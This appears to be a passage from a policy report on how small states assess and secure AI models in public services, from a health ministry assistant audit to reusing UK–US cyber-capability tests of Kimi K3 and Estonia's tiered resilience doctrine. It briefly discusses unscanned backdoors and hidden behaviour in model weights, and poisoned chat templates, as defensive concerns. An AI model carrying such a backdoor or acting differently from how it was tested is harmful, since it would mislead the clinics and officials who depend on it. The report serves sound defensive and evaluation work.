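> The national cyber team spent 100 hours assessing the health ministry's clinical assistant. Its findings apply to the model files, packages and settings listed in the annex. The base model is in safetensors format, and its hash and chat template match the copies on the developer's website. The team found three packages with known flaws, which the ministry has updated. One service account can overwrite the fine-tuned weights, although it only needs to read them. The assistant answered 398 of 400 dose questions correctly, and both errors concerned children. The true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 1.6%. When the team turned off the foreign model, the local model took over, but staff at two of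 five clinics did not know whom to call about questions it could not answer. The team did not scan the weights for backdoors or test the API router. It does not know what data the developer used to train the base model, and it could not inspect the foreign model. It cannot rule out hidden behaviour in either model. Before more clinics use the assistant, the ministry should remove the service account's write permission, require a pharmacist to confirm every dose for a child, and give each clinic a printed dose table and an emergency number. Within three months, it should replace the router with a direct connection to the provider. It should tell the team before changing the model or giving the assistant access to patient records, and immediately if it learns of a break-in at any supplier.

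## Sharing the work with other states and outside evaluators

Some of the gaps in the national team's finding would remain even if the team had more time, because it cannot inspect the foreign model and has little experience scanning weights. It could get help by reusing other governments' assessments, sharing specialists with other states, negotiating with suppliers, or persuading its own government to build more capability.

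### What another state can reuse from the Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can attack computer systems (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

One test measured how far Kimi K3 got towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code they choose, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

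The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Starting with access to the network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

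The health ministry could use these results to answer some of its questions, but not the ones about its own copy of a model:

| The ministry's question | What the assessment offers |
|---|---|
| Could an attacker use Kimi K3 against a small network? | Yes, if the network is weakly defended and the attacker already has access |
| Would the model's safeguards stop this? | They did not in these tests |
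| Is a downloaded copy the model that the evaluators tested? | No hash to compare |
| Do the weights contain a backdoor? | Not tested |
| Does the model give correct drug doses? | Not tested |

A model with a backdoor could have earned the same scores. The evaluators also published their results before the weights were public. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

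The assessment of Moonshot's models was soon out of date. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the new model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. Moonshot's statement may still be true, since the model might have been more capable without the changes. A team that relied on the July scores or the developer's statement could have underestimated the model.

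Other government evaluations have focused on capability too. AISI tested the attack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. Published government evaluations that searched a widely used model's weights for backdoors are hard to find. The UK and the US have good reason to measure what attackers could do with a new model, but a state that relies on their evaluations also accepts their choice of what to test.

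Reusing shared work saves more in expert time than in computing costs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a UK estimate of about £65 for one full attempt at a similar simulated attack, so ten attempts would cost about £650. Building a realistic network and interpreting the results would cost a small state much more. Large evaluators could help these states more by publishing the hash of each file they test and the result of a backdoor scan. Neither would require a new simulated network.

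### Sharing specialists

In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) use Estonia's experience to set out a defence doctrine for small states. They list testing new AI systems among the skills that no country can sustain alone, and recommend sharing these skills with allies. Their example of a working arrangement is EU-CyCLONe, a European network that coordinates governments during cyber crises and operates under the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They give no example of a shared team that tests AI models, which would be a different kind of organisation.

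Sharing could save a lot of time where several states use the same model. In the earlier example, the backdoor scan took 60 hours and removed 6 points of risk, which gave it a priority of 0.10. If ten states with the same risk shared one scan, each would contribute six hours, and the priority would rise to 1.00, the same as for the drill for loss of the API. Coordination would take some extra time, and every state would have to compare its file's hash with that of the scanned file. All ten states would also depend on the same scan, so any backdoor it missed would go undetected in all of them.

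States also have to trust their partners with sensitive information. A shared team would learn which models each ministry uses and where its defences are weak. The partners would need to agree in advance whose system the specialists examine first if two countries need them in the same week.

### What UNIDIR's exercises practised

Countries can practise together without setting up a permanent team. In eight Asia-Pacific countries, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has run tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined attack. Khotcholava (2026), in *Preparing for cyber crises before they occur*, says the exercises are meant to test crisis plans, clarify roles and improve coordination. UNIDIR names Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand in its accounts of its training in the region.

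Of the events described here, a five-day training in Malaysia in April 2026 came closest to the subject of AI supply chains. Its topics included ransomware, supply-chain compromises and AI-enabled disinformation (UNIDIR, 2026). Participants worked through multi-stage attacks and discussed both diplomatic and technical responses. In UNIDIR's Indonesian exercise, ministries, critical infrastructure operators, academics and civil society groups responded to a simulated large-scale incident. UNIDIR also held a week of technical and policy training in Laos (UNIDIR, 2025).

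Thailand offers the clearest example of follow-up. An exercise in May 2025 tested how officials coordinated and made decisions during a major incident. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the exercise identified "a number of practical actions" but doesn't list them. UNIDIR and the Thai government then wrote a national roadmap, and in July 2026 they held a three-day workshop on putting parts of it into practice.

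These are signs that the exercise led to further work, but UNIDIR's accounts of the Thai and Malaysian programmes do not show whether officials later responded faster or made fewer mistakes. Organisers could test this by repeating a similar scenario a year later and comparing how long officials took to identify the affected systems, contact the supplier and switch to a fallback. ITU has run 34 cyber drills involving more than 120 countries over a decade, but those figures also measure participation rather than improvement.

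Canada's foreign ministry funded the Malaysian and Thai programmes, so the host countries probably contributed mainly staff time. This arrangement depends on continued Canadian funding. *UNIDIR and Malaysia join forces on AI and cybersecurity* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reports that Malaysia also held a three-day workshop with UNIDIR on the subject in November 2026. Adding a poisoned chat template or a stolen model hub token to a future exercise would require little more than a new scenario.

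### Negotiating access within Gorsky's window

Gorsky argues that African states have only months to act, citing Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. Training specialists and building data centres would take years. Gorsky therefore recommends borrowing capability through three kinds of agreement: sharing information about threats, adopting safety frameworks that European institutions have already written, and partnering with AI companies.

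The paper dates the first restricted access to Mythos to autumn 2025, but Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 initial partners had access to Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The choice of date changes the forecast's deadline. If the count starts in autumn 2025, at least the first six months had passed before Gorsky presented the paper in June 2026. If it starts in April, the forecast period ran from October 2026 to April 2027. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the forecast came true on AISI's cyber tests about seven months after April.

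Gorsky's list of participants also needs correcting. It includes ENISA, which probably had only an offer of access in June and had access to Mythos 5 by September. In early June, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a few undisclosed Indian organisations would get Mythos Preview, so access was already spreading beyond the American companies, NATO and the EU body that Gorsky names. These corrections don't contradict Gorsky's main complaint, that the early partners included no African organisation.

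ENISA's case suggests that even a well-connected agency may need about three months to get access after receiving an offer. Access may also come with political conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted US export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in an agreement on AI infrastructure. Most small states have less money to offer than the Emirates and would bargain better in a group. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that they ask for published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance and exemptions for allies.

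Contract terms are useful for things the supplier controls, such as telling customers when it changes a model or naming a person to call during an incident. A notice period in a contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the withdrawal in June, because the US government ordered it with immediate effect.

Access to Mythos would help a state find flaws in its software, but someone would still have to fix them. Borrowing a model solves only part of the shortage that Gorsky describes. Gorsky acknowledges that defensive AI tools also need skilled people to run them. The health ministry has only two engineers, so a list of 500 new flaws might be less useful to it than help with the three packages that the national team found.

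### The case for and against national capability

Woodward and Rogoyski agree with Gorsky that states without a frontier AI industry shouldn't try to train frontier models. The cost of the final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, or by about 43 over three years. Algorithmic progress halves the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of about 23 over three years. A state can therefore build an older kind of model for less money each year, but keeping up with the leaders becomes more expensive.

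They see a better case for running existing models on national infrastructure, which they estimate would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a model for a national language would cost less than $10 million. Independent testing and the staff to do it would cost tens of millions a year, several times the whole budget of Ireland's national cyber centre in 2021. These estimates are rough, but they show why a small state might share an evaluation team even if it can afford its own servers.

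Hosting a model locally protects access to it, but someone has to spend years updating libraries, replacing hardware and testing each new model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for serving Kimi K3, well above the 18 GPUs needed just to hold its weights.

The UK has invested in AI but still depends on foreign suppliers. Its public AI computing capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second) within a year, and it has its own evaluation institute, but British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June. Foreign dependence is common elsewhere too. In an index from a US think tank, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of the national AI projects tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

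Open-weight models might make the problem temporary. AISI estimated in July that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and in December found that the gap had broadly held. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably argue that even a delay of months could harm a state under attack, but a six-month delay would matter much less for an assistant that answers routine questions from clinics.

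Open-weight models can also become harder to obtain. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights they have lawfully obtained and keep enough computing power to run them. The ministry could store a copy of its current model at almost no cost, and its server can already run it.

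The four routes differ most in how soon a state can start and whom it then depends on. Times given without a named example are rough estimates.

| Route | Working example | Cost to the state | Time to start | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse foreign assessments | UK–US tests of Kimi K3 | A few analyst hours for each | The day the results appear | The evaluators' choice of models and questions |
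| Share specialists | EU-CyCLONe; UNIDIR's exercises | Staff time, plus a share of any permanent team | Weeks for an exercise; a year or more for a permanent team | Partners' staff and donors' budgets |
| Negotiate with suppliers | ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | Officials' time and any political conditions | About three months for ENISA | The supplier and its government |
| Build national capability | The UK's computing programme and AISI | Tens of millions of dollars a year for testing and staff alone | Months for one server; years for a national facility | Imported chips and the staff to maintain them |

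### Choosing which services must not fail

Estonia's doctrine, published in June 2026, begins with public services instead of AI models. Raieste and colleagues ask each government to name the few functions it cannot lose for even an hour. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* sorts services into three tiers:

- Functions whose loss within minutes or hours would threaten life, public order or the state itself, such as emergency lines, hospital systems and payments between banks.
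- Services that can run in a reduced form for hours or days, such as tax collection and most of the wider health system.
- The rest of the economy, which must meet a basic standard of security.

A service belongs in the top tier only if no reduced version of it would be acceptable. For each function in that tier, the government chooses whether to run it itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share the supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it under a contract that gives the government the right to inspect and to leave. It records who supplies each part, where the supplier is and what will replace it, and then rehearses the replacement.

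In 2017 Estonia suspended security certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. According to Raieste and colleagues, the country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were. This is good evidence for having a fallback, though it is a single case in a country with unusually advanced digital services. The ten authors come from government, banking, technology and academia, and some helped run the systems they describe. They offer no measurements of how much the whole doctrine reduces harm.

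Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that organisations use at least two independent AI suppliers, preferably from different countries, as well as an open-weight model at home. A small state could not afford this for every chatbot. The doctrine supplies a way to choose which systems to protect, which their advice lacks. Under the Estonian test, the state would pay for such protection only where losing the model would stop a service that people cannot do without.

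However, the doctrine requires laws, independent audits and a regulator that can suspend unsafe systems, all of which could take years, so Gorsky's objection to slow plans applies. A state with limited capacity could start with a spreadsheet of its most important services, their suppliers and their fallbacks, and add legal powers later.

Woodward and Rogoyski also warn governments not to let AI plans crowd out basic security, and this advice is easier to act on immediately. They observe that the AI-run attacks reported so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords, but admit that much of this evidence comes from one company's reports about misuse of its own model. The two attacks on LiteLLM are independent evidence, since both used stolen credentials. Updates and narrower permissions would also protect a state if Gorsky is right about the spread of attack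 tools, so the two positions conflict mainly over what to do after these basics.

The health ministry's assistant belongs in the middle tier under the Estonian test, because clinics can use a printed dose table and phone a pharmacist. The country's ambulance dispatch system belongs in the top tier even if it contains no AI. If nobody has checked who can change the dispatch system's software, the national team should probably spend its next 100 hours on that system.
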